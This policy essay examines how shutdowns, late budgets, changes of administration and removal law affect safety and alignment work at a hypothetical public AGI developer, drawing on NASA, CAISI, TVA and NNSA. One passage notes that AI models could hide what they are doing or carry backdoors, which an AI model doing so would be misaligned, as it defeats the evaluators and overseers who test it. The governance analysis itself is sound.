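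A government shutdown can send home most of the staff of an agency that does dangerous work. Nearly three weeks into the 2025 shutdown, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, furloughed 1,400 federal employees and kept about 400, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025) and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said this was the first furlough in the agency's 25 years. *NNSA furloughs 80% of workforce, focus on keeping Pantex and Y-12 open* (Salem, 2025) puts the number who stayed at 375, which would mean 79% of the staff were furloughed.

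Most people who work on the weapons are contractors, and the agency had enough money to pay them until the end of October. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* puts their number at about 70,000. With its full staff of about 1,775, the agency had one federal employee for every 39 contractors, but during the furlough it had one for every 187. The ratio is a crude measure of supervision, since not all federal staff oversee contractors, but it suggests a weakness in the contractor-run form that the Federation of American Scientists favours for a national AI laboratory. In a shutdown, the laboratory could keep training models for weeks on money it already had while the officials responsible for checking its work were furloughed.

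During a funding lapse, a public AGI developer would have to decide which staff could keep working. People monitoring a released model would probably count as protecting life and property. Alignment researchers probably would not, because nobody would be in danger that week if they stopped. Outside checks might stop as well. During one lapse, GAO shut down and could not publish reports, according to a notice on its *Federal Budget* (2022).

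A research team that stops completely during a 43-day shutdown loses 12% of its year. Restarting may take longer than the shutdown itself if the team's work depends on an experiment that cannot pause. GAO found that the 16-day shutdown in 2013 disrupted clinical trials. The wider economy loses a much smaller share. Axios' *Economy could lose $14 billion from prolonged government shutdown, CBO warns* (2025) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost $11 billion, or about 0.04% of a $30 trillion economy, mostly in work that furloughed staff never do.

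### Money that agencies don't spend

Even when Congress passes a full-year budget, the money may not reach the programme. Under a 1974 law, the president can ask Congress to cancel money it has approved and can withhold that money for up to 45 days while Congress decides. If the request comes in the last weeks of the fiscal year, the money can expire before the 45 days end. President Trump did this with about $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025. GAO considers the practice illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued.

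Late budgets put more money at risk of this, because programmes have more left to commit in August. A safety programme that received its money in April and spent the summer recruiting could lose the funds for the salaries it was about to offer.

Agencies can also spend slowly. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes cuts to research, describes growing concern in Congress about agencies delaying, redirecting or failing to spend their money. As part of the response, the Senate's draft bills for 2027 would require more reports and notifications.

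A programme can lose staff even when its budget is large. The nuclear security agency has about $25 billion a year and its biggest workload since the Cold War, but its federal staff fell from 1,991 in early fiscal year 2025 to about 1,755 by early 2026. Presidential directives had limited hiring, and many employees resigned or retired. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO found the agency had reduced its oversight of nuclear material security. Staffing policy caused this cutback, so passing the budget on time would not have prevented it.

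### NASA and science budgets in 2026 and 2027

For fiscal year 2026 the administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, but Congress refused. *NASA is funded. Now what?*, by the advocacy group The Planetary Society, reports that both chambers passed a bill with full funding in January 2026 and that NASA had not ended any active science mission by the end of 2025. The society credits its own campaign for some of this. It may be right, but both appropriations committees had already rejected the cuts the previous summer.

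By late July 2025, about 3,870 NASA employees had signed up for the government's deferred resignation programme, and most were due to leave over the following months. Congress passed the bill protecting the budget more than three months into the fiscal year, when many of those employees had left or were about to leave.

The administration has asked for similar cuts for 2027, and Congress has again resisted. The table's figures come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation and Smith (2026), *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. The House and Senate columns show committee proposals, which neither chamber had passed when the Senate published its version in November.

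| Budget, in billions of dollars | 2026, enacted | 2027, president's request | 2027, House proposal | 2027, Senate proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA, total | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| NASA science | About 7.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| National Science Foundation | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.83 |

The House proposal would leave NASA's total budget almost unchanged but cut its science funding by about $1.3 billion, or 17%. Both the total and the science funding would still be higher than in the request, but a similar shift could hurt long-term safety investment at a public AGI developer, even as its sponsors truthfully said they had protected the budget. The Senate would give science slightly more than it has now, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* sets aside $8.3 billion of NASA's money for Artemis, which it links to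 beating China to the Moon.

Managers have to plan without knowing which version will become law. If NASA spent on science at the 2026 rate until the end of March, it would use about $3.65 billion. If the House figure then became law, NASA would have $2.35 billion for the second half of the year and would have to cut its spending rate by more than a third. A careful manager would therefore hold some money back starting in October, which would slow the science even if the Senate figure eventually became law.

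The House passed the current stopgap on September 1, and it runs until December 11 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). Congress had not finished the 12 yearly spending bills by the end of November. The administration has suggested extending the stopgap to March 31, while some Democrats want an extension that ends in February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Another shutdown would be the third of 2026, after a short one that ended on February 3 and one at the Department of Homeland Security that ran from February 14 to April 30.

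As of December 7, Congress had no funding deal. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate leaders want to combine a funding extension into early 2027 with a defence policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House Republican leaders reportedly prefer a separate funding bill. The parties are also arguing over money for the war with Iran. Without a funding law by Friday night, a shutdown would begin on Saturday, December 12.

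If Congress extends the stopgap to March 31, agencies will have spent half of fiscal year 2027 without a full budget. They will start planning for 2029 at about the same time.

### A hypothetical 5% cut

An imaginary public AGI developer has $10 billion a year, much less than the $100 billion one in earlier examples. It has promised $8 billion to computing companies under contracts it cannot change that year. Of the other $2 billion, $0.8 billion pays for safety work and $1.2 billion for everything else.

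Congress cuts the developer's budget by 5%, or $500 million, which is a quarter of the money the developer can still reallocate.

| | Before the cut | Cut shared evenly | Safety bears it all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing contracts | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Safety work | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion (−25%) | $0.3 billion (−62.5%) |
| Everything else | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion (−25%) | $1.2 billion |
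| Total | $10.0 billion | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

If managers spread a 5% cut evenly across the 20% of the budget that is uncommitted, safety work loses 25% of its funding (5% ÷ 20%). If the developer had committed only half of its budget, the same cut would reduce safety funding by 10%. The U.S.-China commission's plan for multiyear contracts could therefore leave safety work more exposed to cuts, unless the developer also signed long contracts for safety.

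A late cut does more damage. Six months into the year, the developer might have spent half of its uncommitted money, leaving $1 billion, including $400 million for safety. A $500 million cut spread evenly would then halve what each programme had left. If managers tried to take the whole cut from safety, they would use up the safety money and still have to find $100 million elsewhere.

Real agencies tend to cut what they can easily put off. ExecutiveGov's summary of GAO findings on 23 agencies reports that 19 reduced hiring, 19 scaled back training, and 15 revised or delayed maintenance and repairs in response to what were apparently the across-the-board cuts of 2013. NASA's decision to put off buying Shuttle spare parts in the 1980s fits this pattern. This evidence does not show that managers would single out safety, though, and evenly spread cuts would be a reasonable first guess for a developer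 whose leaders cared about safety.

The example assumes that the computing contracts are completely fixed, but the developer might renegotiate them or rent out some of its chips. The cut would also leave the safety team's reserved chips in place, although managers might be tempted to use them to make up for losses elsewhere.

### What yearly budgets do well

Agencies have adapted to stopgap budgets. A 2022 GAO review of three programmes, which covered rent subsidies, college grants and help with energy bills, found that all kept operating without major disruption, though hiring sometimes slowed. Some agencies now schedule contracts and grants later in the year, when they are more likely to have a full budget. However, these programmes mostly hand out money under existing rules. A developer that expected to change its tests for every new model would find it harder to plan around an autumn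 without a full budget.

The best argument for yearly budgets is that they give Congress a regular chance to overrule the president. The administration's NASA requests for 2026 and 2027 would have roughly halved the science budget. If the president could have set that budget alone for five years, NASA would probably have ended some missions by now. At a public AGI developer, Congress could use the same power to protect alignment research from a president who thought it a waste of time, or to cut research that a president wanted to keep.

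Yearly review can also reveal waste or a neglected hazard. GAO examines parts of the president's budget each year to help members of Congress decide what to ask about. It published its findings on the nuclear agency's staff in October 2026, while Congress was still working on the 2027 bills, so legislators had time to respond. A safety programme with guaranteed money might escape such scrutiny. Some safety programmes would deserve to lose their funding, such as one that kept running tests every model already passed.

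Congress can review a programme every year and still miss its dangers, as it did with the Shuttle before the Challenger disaster. If an AGI developer received its funding as one lump sum, legislators would be even less likely to notice if managers moved $300 million out of alignment research.

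## What happens to safety work when the administration changes?

A new president can redirect a safety agency within days, without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. The most direct AI example is a small testing office in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. The office doesn't build models, but its staff do much the same work as a public AGI developer's evaluators would, and they depend on the same elected officials.

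### From safety institute to standards centre

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Using a 1950 defence law, he required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. He also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write testing guidelines. Two days later the department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

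President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, 2025). Days later he signed another order requiring his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting requirement for AI developers lapsed, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed rule it had proposed four months earlier to enforce it.

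The institute survived because the department had set it up under NIST's general powers and Biden's order did not mention it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

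In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name, but Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. Events have since supported MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on long-term risk and accountability.

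Testing grew, and by May 2026, when the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in force on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

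| | At the end of Biden's term | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company reports on very large training runs | Required | Requirement revoked |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements with two companies | Voluntary agreements with at least five |
| Main concerns | National security and wider harms to society | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models |
| Test results | Published for some models | No longer published |
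| Congress's funding ceiling | $10 million (fiscal 2024) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) |

The important change for long-term safety investment is in which risks the centre is asked to study. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". An evaluator can demonstrate today that a model helps people break into computers, but nobody can yet demonstrate that a model three generations away will deceive its developers. The new mission covers backdoors and covert malicious behaviour, but only in the systems of US adversaries. American models could also hide what they are doing, and finding out whether they do is a large part of alignment research.

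### A turbulent 2026 under the same president

In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for the centre and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

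By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. After Trump's September order on terminology, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some other agencies still write "AI".

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre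 more influence and money.

Both could happen, but moving the officials probably makes the centre more vulnerable to the next change of administration. A new president replaces most White House staff immediately, and would have more reason to distrust test results from people who had worked for their predecessor.

Most of these problems had nothing to do with a change of party, because Trump was president throughout. He also changed direction on testing in June 2026, when he asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes this as a shift from his administration's hands-off approach. A public AGI developer could therefore face a new mission, a new director and a new reporting line within one term.

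### Ten million dollars a year

For fiscal 2026, Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million could go to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress set no minimum for the centre. The limit was the same as the Safety Institute's in fiscal 2024, although the centre had since taken on at least three more companies and a part in the June testing order. Britain's equivalent has about eight times as much funding.

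Even so, Congress has been fairly friendly to the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he admitted that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more funding but worried about endangering the bill. Avoiding an argument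 over money may have helped make the vote unanimous.

After the committee vote, both chambers would still have to pass the bill before it had any effect. Even then, it would only be an authorisation and would provide no money. Congress had not settled the centre's 2027 funding by early December, and in November the Associated Press still put its allocation at $10 million a year.

### Britain changed the name without changing the government

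Britain is a useful comparison because its AI safety institute was renamed months after the governing party changed. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and it became the UK AI Safety Institute later that year. Labour won the election in July 2024 and kept the institute as it was. Seven months later, the same government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

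The American renaming came less than four months after the British one, so much of the change may have happened under any president. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) argues that Trump is not the only cause of the trend. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before his election, when it had a promising AI company of its own to protect. Lobbying and AI's commercial success also made governments more enthusiastic about AI.

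The comparison is imperfect, though, because Britain renamed its institute three weeks after Trump took office, when British ministers had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with him. The American change also went further, since Lutnick gave the centre the task of guarding American companies against foreign regulation, an odd job for a body that tests those companies' models. The British institute kept a much larger budget. Five months after dropping "safety" from its name, it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with outside partners, so such a change evidently doesn't force an institute to abandon alignment.

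Kraus has a more specific explanation for the American case. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the phrase has sometimes covered work on misinformation and diversity. An administration that dislikes those subjects may distrust everything that shares the label, including research on whether a model obeys its operators. If so, a public AGI developer could help protect alignment research by keeping it separate from more partisan subjects.

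### Constellation and the agencies that disappear

NASA's Constellation programme was cancelled after a change of administration. President George W. Bush announced in January 2004 that astronauts would return to the Moon by 2020, and NASA began work on two rockets, a lander and the Orion capsule. President Obama appointed an expert committee under Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, which reported in 2009 that human spaceflight was on an "unsustainable trajectory". The committee thought NASA needed about $3 billion more a year to do anything worthwhile beyond low Earth orbit. Obama proposed cancelling the programme in February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it.

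Congress resisted the cancellation. Its fiscal 2010 budget law had already barred NASA from ending Constellation without congressional approval, and stopgap laws the following winter kept that ban in place. In January 2011 NASA's inspector general warned that the agency could spend up to $215 million by the end of February on work it would otherwise have cancelled or cut back. Congress also ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket and keep the Orion capsule, both of which later flew the Artemis missions.

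NASA's Constellation program had contractors and employees in several states, and members of Congress from those states fought to keep its hardware. Few legislators would have the same reason to save a public developer's interpretability team. FEMA's Project Impact, which involved less money than Constellation, ended within weeks of a new president taking office.

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about 60% had been terminated by the end of that period. Agencies were more likely to be terminated once their political opponents had taken power. Political scientists had previously thought that agencies almost never ended. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 (85%) still existed in 1973, but it compared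 only those two years, so it missed any agency created and ended between them.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programmes instead of agencies in *After Enactment* (2010), which covers every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. They found that many programmes ended and that Congress restructured many others. A programme was more likely to end, be restructured or lose money when the party balance in Congress had shifted substantially since its creation.

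Neither study is about AI or scientific laboratories, and both rely on observed changes that might have had other causes. They are also of little use for understanding a body like CAISI, which a study of terminations would probably count as a survivor because it stayed at NIST and kept most of its testing work.

A long research project will usually span a change of administration. The presidency passed to the other party at six of the nine inaugurations from 1993 to 2025. A five-year project started on a random day between January 1989 and January 2025 would have had a 75% chance of spanning a change of party. Only projects started in the first three years of the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama presidencies would have avoided one, because each of those presidents served two terms.

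### Abolition, redirection, lost staff and lost trust

Suppose a government-run AGI developer has 20 researchers on a five-year alignment project, a total of 100 person-years of work. A new administration arrives halfway through, with 50 person-years still to do.

If the new leaders abolish the team, the project loses all 50 researchers unless another agency takes them in. If they instead move everyone to short-term testing of the next model, the project also loses all 50, but the developer's safety headcount and budget stay the same.

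If 10 of a project's 20 researchers leave, the loss depends on how quickly the developer can replace them. If each post takes six months to fill and each new hire works at half speed for a year, the project loses one person-year per departure, or 10 in total. That assumes the replacements are as good as the researchers who left and that the people who designed the project stay. The real loss could be much larger, especially if AI companies outbid the developer for replacements.

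Researchers disagree about how often civil servants leave for political reasons. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career staff were more likely to leave after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations and found no such pattern among civil servants as a whole.

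The two results may be compatible, since senior staff are a small part of the workforce. Spenkuch and colleagues also found that procurement officers who stayed on after their party lost the White House oversaw contracts with larger overruns and longer delays than when their party held it, probably because they were less motivated. Both datasets end before 2025, when the administration pushed federal employees to leave in larger numbers than either study covered, so they may understate how many employees a determined president can push out.

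CAISI can't compel anyone to hand over a model, so its work depends on companies trusting its staff to protect their secrets and report honestly. They still seem to, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which could test that trust. The public has less basis for trusting CAISI because it can no longer read the centre's results.

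A public developer would have the models in-house, so it would mostly need its own researchers to trust that their projects will continue. A good scientist might not start a five-year project after seeing the last one stopped in its third year. That reluctance would damage alignment research even if the next administration made no changes to it, and the damage would not appear in any budget.

Redirecting researchers to other work is probably the greatest danger to multi-year alignment research. It can stop as much work as abolishing a program, but new leaders can do it by memo and legislators are less likely to notice. This happened at CAISI. Losing staff may do more lasting harm, since redirected researchers can return to their old project if they are still there. Redirection also tends to make staff leave, because a researcher who joined to study deception in models may not want to spend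 four years testing them for hacking skills.

### Can a new administration repair neglect?

Elections also let a country fix its mistakes. If a public AGI developer neglected alignment for four years, a new president could appoint a better director and move money to alignment in the first week. Protections against presidential interference would also prevent these corrections.

Constellation, NASA's Moon programme under Bush, is a partial example. Obama's advisers had good evidence that it could not reach the Moon on its budget, and its supporters had let the funding shortfall grow for years. Ending it freed NASA to pay companies to carry astronauts, which eventually worked. But the United States could not launch its own astronauts from 2011 to 2020, and the Moon landing Bush had planned for 2020 still has not happened.

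The AI record is more encouraging in one respect, because some safety work returned without a change of administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the Biden order he had revoked 16 months earlier. The new order came after models had become much better at hacking, which suggests that events can push a government back towards safety work whichever party is in power.

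Reversing a cut works better for testing than for long research. An evaluation team can test a new model within weeks of getting access to it. But suppose two parties alternate in power every four years, and one fully funds a 20-person alignment team while the other closes it. If it takes 18 months to hire researchers and get them working again, the team does useful work for only two and a half of every eight years. A steady team half the size would cost the same over those eight years and do the equivalent of four years of the full team's work, 60% more.

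By this calculation, steady funding is better only if it is set at a reasonable level. A developer whose founders protected a tiny alignment budget for ten years would do worse than one whose alignment budget swung between nothing and plenty. Neglect is also easier to lock in by accident, since a director can leave alignment research out of the first budget without anybody having to cancel it.

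## Which legal and funding arrangements can protect safety work?

A president can protect a safety programme with a speech, a budget request and a good appointment, but the next president can undo all of it within weeks. The president who set up the protections may also undo them when a deadline gets close. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this second problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A leader may no longer want to follow a policy when the time comes to carry it out, and people who expect this will not believe the promise.

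Suppose a president promises in 2027 that a public AGI developer will hold back any model its evaluators do not understand. The promise is sensible, because a three-month hold would cost the country $3 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm on average. In October 2028 a hold is required just before the election, and the president would give up another $4 billion of public money to avoid the embarrassment. The hold now costs the president the equivalent of $7 billion, which exceeds the $5 billion benefit, and most of that benefit would come under a later president. The developer therefore releases the model.

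The usual remedy is to give the decision to a board that does not care about the election, which would compare $5 billion with $3 billion and hold the model. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. The equivalent here is a board that worries about accidents more than voters do. It would sometimes hold a safe model, but by Rogoff's argument some excess caution is worth accepting.

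In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe argued that groups in power expect to lose it, so they insulate agencies by making them hard for opponents to redirect, even if the agencies work less well as a result.

Bennett McCallum raised the main objection to delegation in 1995. A government that would break its promise can also take back the power it delegated, so delegation may only move the problem. In the example, the president gains the equivalent of $2 billion by overriding the hold. The board protects the hold only if the delay, lawsuits or lost support from removing the board would outweigh that gain. Insulation is therefore a matter of degree, and each arrangement can be judged by how much trouble it causes anyone who tries to get around it.

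### Money that arrives on time

Advance appropriations are the most direct answer to late budgets. Congress approves money that an agency can start spending in a later fiscal year, so the agency has it on October 1 even if that year's budget is late. Congress began doing this for veterans' medical care after a 2009 law, and veterans' hospitals stayed open through the shutdowns of 2013 and 2025. An alignment team funded this way could hire in the autumn instead of waiting for spring.

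Advance funding protects well against delay but poorly against a president and Congress who agree to cancel it, as happened with public broadcasting. From the 1970s, Congress usually funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to keep politicians away from programming. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion, two years' worth, and the corporation soon announced that it would close. The Senate vote was 51 to 48. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, but the 1974 law on withheld funds lets a simple majority cancel money.

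With multiyear funding, an agency does not have to rush to spend its money before the fiscal year ends in September, and a president cannot make the money expire by withholding it in August. But the department still chooses how to spend it. Congress provided about $11 billion for chip research in 2022, to be spent over five years, and Biden's officials promised much of it to a nonprofit called Natcast. In August 2025, new officials at the Commerce Department changed the plan and took back up to $7.4 billion, though Congress had not changed the law.

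Congress could also reserve a share of the developer's budget for safety. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its managers set aside 3% of its budget, later 5%, for research on ethical, legal and social questions, and a 1993 law made 5% the minimum for the genome centre at the National Institutes of Health. The rule continued to protect this spending after the project ended in 2003, but critics complained that the research produced papers and had little effect on policy.

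In the earlier example of a 5% cut, safety lost a quarter of its $0.8 billion. If the law reserved safety's original 8% share of the budget, safety would get $0.76 billion, a loss of 5%. Everything else outside the computing contracts would fall from $1.2 billion to $0.74 billion, a 38% cut. Managers would then have a strong incentive to relabel other spending as safety, such as a customer-service filter that blocks rude replies or security guards for the data centre. The law would need to define safety work, and someone outside the developer would need to check that the money went to it.

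### Income of its own

An organisation that earns its own money does not depend on the government's budget calendar. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is funded by interest on the bonds it holds and fees from banks, and sends any surplus to the Treasury. When higher interest rates pushed it into losses in 2022, it kept operating as before because it can create the money it spends, which an AGI developer could not do.

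The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies electricity to about ten million people, is a closer model. At first, Congress paid for all of its operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privatizing the Tennessee Valley Authority*, appropriations for the power business ended in 1959 and the rest ended by 1999. The TVA now funds itself through electricity sales and bonds. Its board sets wholesale prices without another regulator's approval, and a government shutdown does not interrupt its revenue. Congress keeps some control by capping the TVA's debt at $30 billion, a limit it last raised in 1979.

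Steady income did not make the TVA careful. In December 2008 a dike failed at its Kingston coal plant in Tennessee and released more than five million cubic yards of wet coal ash onto nearby land and into the river. The TVA's inspector general later found that the corporation might have prevented the spill by acting on earlier warnings, and that managers had chosen not to put ash ponds under its dam safety programme. The clean-up cost over $1 billion. The law requires the TVA to keep rates as low as feasible, which gives managers a reason to put off repairs. No appropriations committee was asking about the dike each year, though one might not have asked even if it had funded the TVA.

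Customer fees could create a worse incentive at an AGI developer. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $400 million a month. A three-month hold would cost $1.2 billion in lost sales, one and a half times the safety budget in the example. If the developer were funded by appropriations alone, the same hold would cost it no revenue. A levy on sales of existing models would be better, because customers would keep paying it during a hold and the safety team's budget would not depend on the next release.

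Fees do little to protect an agency's budget if someone else controls the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges the industry for nearly all of its budget, but Congress still has to appropriate the money every year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, can draw on the Federal Reserve's earnings without asking Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted the bureau to do much less, told the Fed that the bureau would not take its next payment. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Independent funding shielded the bureau from a hostile Congress only until Congress changed the law, and it gave no protection against a hostile director.

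### Who can fire the leaders?

Congress's standard way to protect an agency's leaders used to be to create a board, give its members long, overlapping terms, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

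In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service did not fit his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officers who use this power act on the president's behalf and the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

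Trump had already removed dozens of officials covered by such laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They included Democratic members of agencies that deal with unsafe products and workplace discrimination, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Within two weeks of the ruling, he also dismissed the members of the Election Assistance Commission, a small body that helps states run elections. Turley's *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (2026) treats this as the first use of the newly confirmed power. In Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026), critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could be a target.

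The ruling probably damages the Sanders bill too, since it gives its commissioners the same protection from dismissal that the Court rejected.

The Federal Reserve kept its protection. On the same day, in a separate case, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Fed's board while she fights her dismissal over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before joining it. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the five-to-four majority held that the president must give them notice and a chance to answer before removing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is the only exception so far. The majority based the exception on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept at a distance from the president, and an AGI laboratory has no such precedent.

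A public AGI developer might still argue that it has no executive power. The Court used the term for officials who write binding rules, judge disputes and sue private parties, and a laboratory that trains models does none of these things. Roberts also noted that some bodies Congress has chartered, such as Georgetown University, have no executive power. I doubt the argument would get far for a laboratory with a $100 billion federal budget and military customers, but the Court has not settled which bodies have executive power.

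A purely investigative safety body has a better case for protection from dismissal, because the Court distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from enforcement. That case weakens as a safety board gains power to stop the developer's work. Congress could protect investigators by putting them in its own branch, as it did with GAO, whose head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. Such a body could inspect the developer and publish its findings, but it could not run the developer or veto a training run.

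The law is unsettled below board level. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by an agency's head. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Court's reasoning may also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants, who would include most of a government laboratory's engineers.

### When the president replaces the board

Directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) have never been protected from dismissal, so their record suggests what other boards can now expect. The nine directors serve staggered five-year terms, which should stop any one president from replacing them quickly. But Trump fired two of them in his first term after the TVA decided to outsource work overseas, and the TVA reversed the decision, according to WPLN News.

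In spring 2025 Trump fired two more TVA directors within a week, including the chair (WFAE, *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members*, 2025). Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, calls the firings "perfectly legal". They left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, which made it harder to finish plans and to send a nuclear project to regulators. Trump removed a third director that year. The board could not vote again until four of his nominees took office on January 12, 2026 (Beecher Local, *TVA to keep two coal-fired power plants operating indefinitely*, 2026).

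A month later the new board voted unanimously to keep open two coal plants, Kingston and Cumberland, that a previous board had planned to close. Cumberland had a long history of pollution violations, according to Ars Technica's *Trump admin’s coal investments assist plants with repeated violations* (2026). The TVA's finance chief gave rising electricity demand as the main reason and also credited Trump, Utility Dive reports. Demand had risen, so a board of Biden appointees might have delayed the closures too, but the firings probably made some difference. The TVA had its own income, a permanent charter and staggered board terms, yet a president willing to fire directors still changed its policy within a year.

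Creating an agency by statute protects it less than it once seemed to. The US Agency for International Development had a statutory basis, but the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 without waiting for Congress to repeal the law. A statute still has some value because it gives employees and members of Congress grounds to sue and gives the next president a legal basis for rebuilding the agency. The proposed law for CAISI would add roughly these benefits.

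### The Navy's eight-year director

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is an American government organisation that has successfully managed a dangerous technology for decades. It designs, builds and maintains the reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

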